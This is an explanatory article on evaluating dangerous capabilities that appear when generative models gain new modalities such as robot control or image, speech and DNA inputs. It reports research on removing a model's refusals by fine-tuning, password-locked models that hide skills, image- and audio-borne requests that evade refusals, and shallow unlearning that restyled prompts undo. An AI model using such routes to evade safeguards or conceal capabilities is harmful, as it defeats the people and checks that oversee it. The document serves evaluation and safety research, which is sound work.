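# Evaluating dangerous capabilities that appear when a generative model is adapted to a new modality

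## What capability evaluations measure and how a model is given a new modality

A generative model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text, images, video or other data and can produce more of the same kind. Before a powerful model is released, its developer, and sometimes a government institute, conducts a dangerous capability evaluation to check whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. Evaluators usually test the model in the form that the public will get, but people often adapt models after release. Engineers have turned chatbots into programs that operate a computer, and video generators into controllers for robot arms. Such adaptations give the model a new way of acting or a new modality, meaning a kind of input or output such as sound, images or motor commands. The adapted model may be able to do things that nobody tested for.

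### From a score to a threshold

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, from the perspective of Google DeepMind, where they work. Evaluators first ask who might want to do damage, by what route, and which steps an AI model could make easier. They then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which access to the model would significantly increase such a person's power to do severe harm, compared with existing tools. Above that level, the developer has to add safeguards. Finally, the evaluators choose proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that use the same skills, and score the model on them. A low score supports an "inability" argument that the model cannot do the dangerous thing and so needs no special safeguards.

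Biology usually gets the most attention. Shah and colleagues rank it above chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons because contagion spreads the damage, attack is easier than defence, and the barrier to entry is fairly low. Cyberattack and AI research are also standard domains. AI research is included because a model that speeds up the building of stronger models makes the other risks arrive sooner. Shah and colleagues also list persuasion. Evaluators look at autonomy too, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests of its most worrying form, the abilities that would let a system undermine human control.

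The cheapest capability test is a multiple-choice exam on a subject such as laboratory technique. Human markers can instead grade free-form answers, or the model can use software tools to attempt a real activity, such as breaking into a practice network. In a human uplift trial, people try a difficult task with the model's help, and evaluators measure how far they get. This comes closest to testing whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, but nobody can ethically run such a trial to the end. Evaluators can find out whether a model helps an amateur pass an exam on making a pathogen, but they can only guess whether the amateur could then make one.

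The comparison between score and threshold is imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose biology threshold is a model that enables a person with only introductory biology to develop a weapon. The developer tests for this with public question sets such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio, but doesn't state how many correct answers would mean a model had crossed the threshold. The reviewers gave the framework 10 percent for quantitative thresholds. Models also keep improving between evaluations, so Shah and colleagues describe a safety buffer that triggers an alert some months, or some amount of computing power, before a model reaches the threshold.

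### Why a score belongs to a setup

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. Shah and colleagues aim for the performance a motivated bad actor could plausibly get from the model. They cite a case where tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. Weak elicitation can make a result nearly meaningless. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), lightly elicited models already scored near one of the evaluators' own thresholds, and the evaluators conceded that more effort might have pushed the models over it.

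*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training. An evaluator never tests weights alone, because something has to feed them input, control how long they run and handle the output.

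*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six leading models far more tokens than published tests usually allow, without changing the models' weights. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the limit from one million to ten million tokens per attempt raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. A larger budget added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and almost nothing on a software engineering benchmark or a medical one. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. These results somewhat overstate the gains, because a model got credit if any of its repeated answers was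 correct, and in many runs the testers told it whether each answer was right, which a real user often could not do. The FrontierMath sample also had only twelve problems.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) varied the scaffold, the program that calls the model, passes it tools and determines what happens next. On the harder of two levels of GAIA, a benchmark of web-browsing and file-reading tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points across three scaffolds. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different browsing tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results showed the opposite.

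So a score describes a specific set of weights in a specific setup. Neither experiment changed the weights or added a new kind of output, but adapting a model to a new modality can do both.

### How engineers reuse a trained network

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to turn the numbers it receives into new ones. During training, the network learns to represent useful patterns, which researchers call features. Bengio and colleagues explain that in an image network, early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine them into faces or objects. The first long round of training, on broad data, produces a base model. Adaptation works because reusing the base model's features takes much less training than learning them from scratch.

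*mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025) adapts Cosmos-Predict2, an open-source video generator with two billion weights, to control a robot arm. Given five frames of video and a written instruction, the generator produces the frames that should come next. If the frames show a robot arm beside a parcel and the instruction is to pack it, the generator can draw the arm packing the parcel. It outputs only images, so it cannot move a motor. But it can draw the motion well only if its inner layers hold information about where the arm is going, and a small added network can learn to read that information.

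*Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) puts the arrangement in two lines:

video = f(v₀, c)

actions = g(ψ₀, …, ψᵢ), where ψᵢ = fᵢ(v₀, c)

Here f is the generator, v₀ is the starting image, c is the instruction, and ψᵢ stands for the features in the generator's i-th hidden layer. The reused network f is the backbone, and the added part g is the action head, which turns features into motor commands. Together they form a policy, which *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model of the probability of the next actions given the current observation and, optionally, an instruction. Other teams attach action heads to models that read images and write text.

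The robot may also need an input that the generator never had, such as the current angles of its joints. A small layer called a projector converts this new data into lists of numbers of the size the rest of the network works with. In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) use about the simplest projector possible for FLUX-mimic, their factory robot policy. It is a single linear layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of the robot's readings. This projector feeds the action head, whereas the projector used to teach a language model to see usually feeds the backbone.

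To train the head, people steer the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. The backbone processes the images, the head predicts the commands, and the training procedure adjusts the head's weights to reduce the error. Pai and colleagues trained their heads on 1 hour 33 minutes of recordings for one task and 2 hours 14 minutes for another. The resulting robot succeeded in 72 percent of attempts at packing and 93 percent at handing over a package. In operation, the generator does not have to finish its video, because one pass through part of the network gives the head enough information to produce a short run of commands. FLUX-mimic predicts twenty actions at a time, and the robot carries out the first eight before the policy predicts again.

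What happens to the backbone in all this is a matter of choice, and engineers have roughly three options.

Developers can freeze the base model, leaving its weights unchanged and training only the parts they add. An adapter is a small trained part added to a base model whose weights stay mostly or wholly fixed. It does not have to be at the end of the network. *From Video to Control* (2026) describes VidMan, a robot policy whose designers froze a video model and inserted light adapters layer by layer to predict actions from its intermediate features.

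Full fine-tuning is the other extreme, in which training may change every weight. Chisari and colleagues do this with FLUX-mimic, although they let the backbone change more slowly than the head. Full fine-tuning can move the model furthest from its original form and needs the most memory and computing power.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies in between. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then uses

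W′ = W + BA

The product BA is the same size as W, but A and B together contain only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many as W. B starts at zero, so the network behaves exactly as before until training changes it. BA can express only a limited range of changes to W. The engineer can keep A and B as a small separate file or add their product to W permanently. Pai and colleagues first used LoRA to adapt the generator to about 200 hours of robot video, then froze the generator while they trained the head.

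Those 200 hours are a reason to be careful with claims that adaptation takes few resources. An adaptation budget is the data, computing power, skill and time available for the change, and headline figures often count only the last stage. FLUX-mimic sorted soft foam parts into slots with 45 percent success after training on one hour of recordings with motor commands, and 95 percent after eight hours. But its backbone had already been trained on video from the developers' whole industrial collection, which included the same task.

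### What the test of the released form leaves open

An evaluator testing Cosmos-Predict2 before its release could have scored its videos but not its success rate at packing parcels, because the model in that form had no arm to pack with. It would have been a mistake to read the missing score as a lack of ability. If the task had been dangerous, the inability argument would have applied to the generator alone and shown little about the generator with an arm. This raises the question of what a test of the released form shows about the adapted form that people go on to use.

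One answer is that good elicitation already covers this case. If evaluators should match what a motivated bad actor would do, and such an actor would train an action head, then evaluators should train one too. But they cannot build every adapter anyone might think of. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a model's performance can always be improved further, and that nobody has settled how much effort is enough. In practice, some obvious adapters go untested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists coupling language models to biological tools as a potentially high-impact ability that it did not assess.

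How much this matters depends on who holds the weights and what they can do with them.

The developer can change the model in any way, including retraining the whole network or adding a modality, and can test the result before anyone outside sees it. If an adapted version is dangerous, the developer can withhold it.

Customers of a fine-tuning service have much less freedom. They send in training examples, and the company adjusts the model but keeps the weights on its own machines, an arrangement known as closed weights. Customers normally cannot read the model's hidden features, so they cannot attach their own action head, and the company can inspect their data or close their account. However, Hou and colleagues describe robot policies that represent motor commands as codes in a language model's ordinary vocabulary, so a customer could in principle train a new kind of output through a service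 that handles only text.

With open weights, anyone can download the model and, given the data and computing power, use all the methods above. Pai and colleagues built their robot policy on an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing weights is irreversible: the developer cannot recall the copies, force an update on them or see how people use them, and users can train the safeguards away. If closed weights were stolen, their developer would be in much the same position. AISI found that the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, trailed the leading closed models by only four to seven months on hacking tasks.

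The Singapore Consensus calls for tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before a developer releases a model's weights. Evaluators can retest a closed model when a new kind of adapter appears, and the company can still change what it offers. With an open model, they have to anticipate new adapters, because the weights will already be public by the time someone builds one.

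## Telling an ability the model already had from one the adaptation supplied

### Three reasons for a score of zero

A base model can score zero on a test because it has no way to answer, as with Cosmos-Predict2 and the robot arm. Such a score contains no information about the model.

Sometimes the interface exists but nobody has trained the model to use it. A language model can write any string of text, including the codes that some robot policies use for motor commands, but the codes it writes will mostly be meaningless until it has trained on robot data. A score of zero before that training is a real test result, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from identical scores (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*).

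In other cases the developer has trained the model not to answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long written biology questions because it refused them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired kind of answer. They also trained the model on biology and web browsing, and it ended up scoring higher than the human experts on the same questions. Researchers sometimes suppress an ability on purpose, as Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) did in *The Elicitation Game* with models that show a skill only when given a password.

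### The best score within a budget

Let C(M, b) be the best score achievable on a given test by adapting model M with adaptation budget b. At b = 0, the tester can use prompts and tools but cannot change the weights or add components. C never falls as b grows, because part of a larger budget can be left unused. An experiment gives only a lower bound on C, because a better engineer might have achieved a higher score with the same budget.

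The budget has to be part of the definition. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class if someone puts a suitable list of numbers, called a soft prompt, in front of the input. The prompt in effect stores example inputs with their answers, and the network averages the answers to the nearest examples. So the knowledge comes from whoever wrote the prompt, and the prompt can get very long. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to

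n^(−2α/(2α + d))

where n is the length of the prompt, d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the function is. With α = 1 and two dimensions, halving the error takes a prompt four times as long. With twenty dimensions it takes one about 2,000 times as long. Given an unlimited budget, then, even an untrained network could do a great deal, and it would be hard to say what any particular model was contributing.

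Wallace and colleagues stated their budget. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. Other attackers have less. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Whether a model is dangerous can therefore depend on the value of b.

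Three differences follow from the definition. U is an untrained network with the same design as M, and P is the best public alternative to M.

gain from adaptation = C(M, b) − C(M, 0)

share owed to pretraining = C(M, b) − C(U, b)

marginal risk of release = C(M, b) − C(P, b)

Suppose a new video generator scores 0 percent at handling laboratory equipment because it has no motor output. After a team adds an action head, it scores 60 percent. With the same data and computing power, the team gets 10 percent from a network that starts from random weights and 45 percent from the best public generator. The gain from adaptation is 60 points. Pretraining, the base model's original training, accounts for 50 of those points (60 minus 10), and the marginal risk over the best public generator is 15 points (60 minus 45).

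The 60 points matter to an evaluator deciding whether it is enough to test the released form. Here it clearly isn't.

The 50 points matter to anyone deciding whether to restrict access to pretrained weights. If the network trained from scratch had reached 55 percent, the gain would still be 60 points, but denying an attacker all pretrained weights would lower his score by only 5 points. A government would then do better to look at who can get the robot data and the laboratory equipment.

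The 15 points matter to a developer deciding whether to publish this model. If the public generator had also reached 60 percent, publishing the new one would add nothing on this test, even though pretraining would still account for 50 points.

A capability threshold applies to C(M, b) itself. If the threshold in this example were 50 percent, the new model would cross it and the public one would not, so these 15 points would matter more than a rise from 10 to 25. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even adversarial fine-tuning did not bring the larger model to the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and that on most biology tests some other open model already scored at or near the same level.

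A fair estimate of marginal risk requires adapting the new model and its rivals with the same budget. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models, and they acknowledged that this underestimated the rivals. This errs on the safe side for a release decision because it overstates how much the new model adds. Comparing an unadapted new model with an adapted rival would understate the marginal risk.

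The choice of baseline is more contentious. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI systems with a world that includes the riskiest models already available, and it found company policies inconsistent about which baseline they meant. Suppose four successive public models score 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent. Each adds only 15 points over its predecessor, but together they raise the best publicly available score from 0 to 60 percent. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds the practical objection that companies find it very hard to evaluate a competitor's model accurately, so they may wrongly decide that their own safeguards no longer matter.

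### Control experiments

Estimating how much of an ability comes from pretraining requires a random initialisation control, in which the team replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the adaptation with everything else unchanged. This control is needed because a random network can perform some tasks once adapted. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle of a small random network and trained only the layers that encode its input and decode its output. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on adding ten-digit numbers and on finding an item in a long list. A narrower random network, with 16 numbers per token instead of 1,024, got only 27 percent of the additions right. Random networks were also poor at memorising arbitrary facts, storing about 5 percent of a list, compared with 80 percent for a fully trained network.

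Another control compares a frozen pretrained backbone with a frozen random one. If the pretrained one does much better, its features already held something useful for the task. A low score from the pretrained backbone is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that the small added part cannot use.

Varying the data dose means adapting the model with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and comparing the scores. A model that already has the ability should need few examples to show it. Donoway and colleagues turn this into a measurement called excess description length:

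EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term adds up the model's prediction error ℓ on each training answer yᵢ, given its input xᵢ, just before the model trains on that example. The second term is the average error of the finished model θ* on new examples, multiplied by the number of training examples n. The difference estimates how much reusable information the training put into the model. If the answers are random, the difference is near zero because there is nothing general to learn. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and finds that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

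This method can give misleading results for a new modality. A model often learns only the format of the answer from the first few examples, so its score can jump before any real ability develops. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. It is less clear how to do that with motor commands, where the whole output is the answer.

The last control is a matched weaker backbone, an older or smaller base model given the same kind of adapter, data and tuning. Comparison with a random network can show that pretraining helps, but evaluators have to compare pretrained models to learn whether better pretraining produces a more capable adapted model. They need to know this to judge what the next base model might do.

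### The debate over probes

Language researchers faced a version of this problem well before it arose in robotics. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal features. An action head works in much the same way but predicts motor commands. When a probe did well, researchers disagreed about whether the network's features already encoded the property or the probe had learned the task from its own training examples.

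Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing a probe on a task where every word in the vocabulary has a random label, so that the probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. On features from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The larger probe was only 0.1 points better on parts of speech but much better at memorising random labels, so its success was weaker evidence that ELMo's features encoded parts of speech.

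Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called the choice between reading out and learning a false dichotomy. In their view, a probe estimates how much information the features carry about a property, and the best probe gives the best estimate, so there is no reason to keep the probe simple. They also showed that a network's features cannot contain more information about a word's grammar than the sentence they came from. By the same argument, a video generator's features hold no more information about the right movement than the camera images and instruction that went in. Pretraining can make that information easier to use, so the head needs less data and computing power. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a formal definition of ease of extraction. One way to measure ease of extraction is to compare C(M, b)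 with C(U, b) at a small budget.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how easily a probe can extract information from a network. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), probes for parts of speech reached 97.7 percent accuracy on one layer of a trained network and 96.8 percent on the same layer of a random network. Using random labels as a control also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell sharply when the features came from a random network, so the control depends partly on the features and does not isolate the probe.

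Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the debate and raised another objection, that a probe may find information the original model never uses. This is a serious problem for explaining how a model works, but it matters much less for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker with a working robot has no reason to care whether the generator used the same features to draw its video. The debate's caution about failed probes still applies. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a negative result is weak evidence of absence, and evaluators should treat a failed adapter the same way.

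### Language models reused on images and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) applied these controls to a change of modality in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They took GPT-2, a language model trained only on text, and froze the layers that do most of its computation. They then trained new input and output layers and a few small sets of weights in between. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs to sort into ten classes, the trained weights were about 0.086 percent of the network. The frozen model sorted 68 percent of the photographs correctly and a larger version 72 percent, compared with 70 percent for a network trained entirely on the photographs. The frozen model also matched or beat published results on predicting how proteins fold. Lu and colleagues suggested that language training had produced machinery for computation in general. However, in their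 random control, a frozen network with random weights scored 62 percent on the photographs, which was already a reason for caution.

Within months Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced the main result to a single setting. Lu and colleagues had used one learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, for nearly every task, and it happened to suit frozen networks and spoil the others. Rothermel and colleagues tried a wide range of rates for each network and got these accuracies, in percent:

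| Backbone | Nested list operations | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Pretrained, frozen | 46.1 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, fully trained | 57.6 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Pretrained, fully trained | 56.3 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Pretraining helped on all three tasks when the backbone stayed frozen. When the whole network was trained, the advantage disappeared on two of them and remained only on the hardest version of the photographs. So the share of an ability due to pretraining depends on how much data and training the untrained network gets, and it can fall to zero once that network has enough to catch up. Tuning effort matters too. If a team tunes its new policy for months and its from-scratch control for an afternoon, the comparison will overstate the benefit of pretraining.

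GPT-2 is small by current standards, and text is very different from photographs. A video generator's pretraining may help much more with controlling a robot, so the percentages from 2021 are weak evidence about today's adaptations.

### What "appears only when repurposed" can mean

The phrase "appears only when repurposed" fits several of these situations but is misleading in some. If a model has no motor output, its robot skills can appear only after someone adds one, which would be just as true of a random network. If a policy trained from scratch does nearly as well, the ability appeared during the adaptation, but the base model contributed little to it. Where a developer has suppressed an ability, nobody needs to repurpose the model to bring it out. Gpt-oss, for example, already had the text output needed for biology answers and needed only further training.

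The phrase makes most sense when a model scores low as released, despite serious elicitation, but high once adapted, and much of the difference comes from pretraining. Even then, "only" is a strong claim, because a video generator that correctly depicts a robot arm packing a parcel has already shown part of the skill, and an evaluator could score the videos. If better videos go with better robot policies across several base models, the released model already shows a warning sign that nobody has been checking for. Testing this requires weaker base models as well as the newest one, because a single model gives only one data point.

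## Adding new inputs to a language model

The first layer of a language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding vector, for each token, and every later layer works on those vectors. An engineer can therefore give the model pictures, sound or DNA by using a second network to turn them into vectors of the same length.

### How the connection works

The usual arrangement is

z = ψ(E(x))

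where x is the new input, such as a photograph. The encoder E is a network that somebody has already trained on that kind of data, and it turns x into feature vectors. The projector ψ converts these to the size of the language model's embeddings. The result, z, enters the language model alongside the embeddings of the user's words. Many vision-language models (VLMs), which read images and text and write text, follow this plan. In the common design that *SineProject* (2025) describes, the projector has just two layers and is the only route from the picture to the language model.

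The link can need very little training. Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*, took four text-only language models with 7 to 32 billion weights, an image encoder with 540 million and a speech encoder with 650 million. They froze all of these and trained only the projectors. For data they used 49,000 sentences, which they printed as images and converted to speech. Each projector learned to make the language model repeat the sentence, by minimising

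L(ψ) = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | ψ(E(x)), s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here x is the printed or spoken version of sentence s, and sₜ is its t-th token. The loss is low when the language model gives each correct token a high probability. On new sentences, the models got 3.7 percent of characters wrong from images and 10.6 percent from speech. Copying out a sentence is an easy task, but to recognise a face or a piece of laboratory equipment, the system needs an encoder that has learned about such things and training pairs that connect them to words.

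*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaVA-1.5, which uses a plain projector, with two models that link the two networks differently. InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model, and IDEFICS inserts extra layers throughout the language model, each of which takes input from the image.

### What carries over from text

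Once a model can recognise something in a picture, it can usually apply what it knows about that thing. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions on 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects, identifying each subject by name or with a picture. The model answered 85.1 percent of the questions correctly when given names and 82.6 percent when given pictures. On questions that required combining two facts, it scored 69.7 percent with names and 66.9 percent with pictures. The team had kept only subjects that the models recognised both ways, so these figures don't measure how often recognition fails.

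Facts that a model learns later, through text alone, carry over much less well to questions asked in speech or images. Kulshreshtha and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni, which already accepted speech and images, to replace certain facts with new ones. Averaged over four text-based training methods, the model gave the new answer 96.0 percent of the time when the question came as text, 37.5 percent when it came as speech and 7.4 percent when it came as an image of the printed words. Training on all three forms raised every figure above 99 percent. Developers who correct a multimodal model through text may therefore change only its answers to typed questions.

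### Refusals

An adapted model may give more harmful answers because it has gained an ability or because it has stopped refusing. Most studies of image and speech safety give the model the same request in different forms. The image or recording adds no useful information, so extra harmful answers suggest that the model has lost a safeguard.

Training a model to accept a new kind of input can damage its refusals even for plain text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, turned Llama-2-Chat, a text model with thorough refusal training, into a vision-language model. Although they first removed unsafe examples from the image data, the rate of harmful answers on text-only tests rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent. On a separate set of image tests, it was 96.2 percent. The model's general language abilities hardly changed.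 Its refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous also fell, from 68 to 19.6 percent. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss in models trained on harmless audio, which could still detect harmful content but no longer refused it.

If the language model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before on text alone, but its refusals may still fail on images. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that Qwen-VL-Chat resisted 70.6 percent of pornographic text inputs, close to the 73.0 percent for its underlying text model, but only 4.2 percent of images with the same meaning. One explanation is that image vectors don't resemble the text vectors that trigger a refusal. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models with a larger distance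 between the two kinds of vector gave more unsafe answers, and that narrowing the distance in LLaVA-1.5 improved safety by up to 16.3 percent. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that 5 directions in a model's internal features were enough to capture safety on text, but capturing it on images took at least 50.

Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open-weight models in 22 settings, some with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The blank image increased refusals in 10 settings, reduced them in 7, and made no clear difference in 5. One LLaVA-1.5 version's refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8 to 29.3 percent, while Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of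 harmless requests rose from 40.0 to 74.1 percent. Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning off, refused nearly 99 percent of harmful requests with or without the image. Because a blank image adds no useful information, these shifts must come from changes in whether the model refuses or answers, not in what it is able to do. Refusals also shifted when the image came after the request, where it could not affect how the model processed the request's words.

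Written safety instructions help less when the harmful request is in an image. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three reasoning models with such instructions on 100 harmful requests. The attack success rate for LLaVA-CoT was zero when the requests came as text and 51.5 percent when they came as images. The gaps for the other two models were 14 and 19 percentage points.

Speech seems to cause less trouble. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but often missed dangers that were clear only from the audio, such as from who was speaking or what was happening in the background. In *RedVox* (2026), text-only input had the lowest odds of a harmful answer, 0.38 times those of the baseline audio condition. The choice of model mattered far more, with the odds for Voxtral 30 times those for GPT-realtime2.

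A model can also refuse fewer harmful requests when it responds in a new form. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 45.7 percent of harmful requests when answering questions about images, but only 4.9 percent when asked to point at an object. Safety training raised the refusal rate for harmful pointing requests to 68.9 percent on a kind of request the training had not covered, while refusals of harmless requests similar to the training data stayed at or below 5.3 percent. Earlier fixes had larger side effects. Lee and colleagues used a separate round of safety training to reduce harmful answers to 0.7 percent on both text and images, but the model's average score on image-understanding tests fell from 64.3 to 42.3 percent.

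### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. It should protect better than a refusal because the model would have nothing left to reveal. Liu and colleagues tested whether unlearning carries over between text and images. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to forget facts about their 250 subjects, using either text alone or text with pictures, and then asked about those facts both ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the method that removed the most knowledge.

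| Unlearning data | Questions by name | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Text only | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Text with pictures | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Text-only unlearning removed about 41 percent of correct answers when the questions used a name, but only 14 percent when they used a picture. Unlearning with pictures carried over better to text, though still incompletely. A developer who tested only by name would have greatly overestimated how much knowledge text-only unlearning had removed.

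Balaji and colleagues found the opposite pattern. After they used text to make three VLMs unlearn harmful answers, harmful requests printed as images succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in all three. Unlearning through images carried over less well to text. A safety classifier still flagged 13.9 percent of LLaVA's answers to harmful text requests as unsafe, compared with 2.8 percent for InstructBLIP. These results probably differ from those of Liu and colleagues because the two teams meant different things by unlearning. Balaji and colleagues also trained their models to give a fixed refusal, and a general tendency to refuse may spread to images more easily than the loss of thousands of separate facts. The suppression was shallow, since the team recovered up to 58 to 69 percent of the suppressed behaviours by printing harmful requests in a wider range of styles.

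A model can also score low after unlearning even though it retains some of the knowledge. In *PULSE* (2025), unlearning with images reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 9.6 percent on picture questions, but only from 76.8 to 35.2 percent on text questions. The training may have broken the link between the picture and the knowledge, leaving much of the knowledge in place.

All these experiments started with models that already accepted images and then applied unlearning. Someone who downloads an unlearned text model and adds a projector reverses that order, and these results don't show whether the unlearning would still work.

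### DNA, proteins and cells

The same design works for biological data. BioReason, as *GenoMorph* (2026) describes it, joins Qwen3, a language model, to Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 stays frozen, and the projector is a single linear layer. A later system, BioReason-Pro, does the same for proteins. According to *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026), its two-layer projector converts vectors of 1,536 numbers into vectors of 2,560. One matrix of that shape has about 3.9 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model. The projector in *BioVERSE* (2025) can connect any biological encoder whose features an engineer can extract. Developers often modify the language model too. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on it along with a protein projector.

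BioReason-Pro's prompt includes, in text, the organism, known features of the protein and a first guess at its functions. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model used the protein sequence. To test that, evaluators would have to remove or swap the sequence and see whether the answer changed.

Single-cell models, which work with measurements of gene activity, provide some evidence of new ability. *Open World Knowledge Aided Single-Cell Foundation Model with Robust Cross-Modal Cell-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports ablations in which training such a model together with text descriptions raised its accuracy at naming cell types from 95.2 to 97.6 percent on blood cells and from 71.1 to 78.0 percent on spleen cells. No refusals were involved, so this is a real gain in ability, though a modest one on a harmless task. Some biological data needs no adapter. *Towards Applying Large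 Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes text models that read a cell as a list of gene names, ordered by activity, and compete with a specialised model on some tasks. Evaluators can test that ability in the models as released.

### Abilities that developers tried to leave out

Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. This exclusion is meant to prevent the model from developing an ability, so undoing it means either teaching the model that ability or finding that the model learned it anyway.

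*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in human viruses. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Evo 2 scored 0.034 as released and 0.164 after fine-tuning on viral data. But a linear probe on the original model's hidden features scored 0.159 without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, and further training barely improved the probe.

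The three differences defined earlier give a clearer view of the probe result:

gain from adaptation ≈ 0.159 − 0.034 = 0.125

share owed to pretraining ≈ 0.159 − 0.104 = 0.055

marginal risk of release ≈ 0

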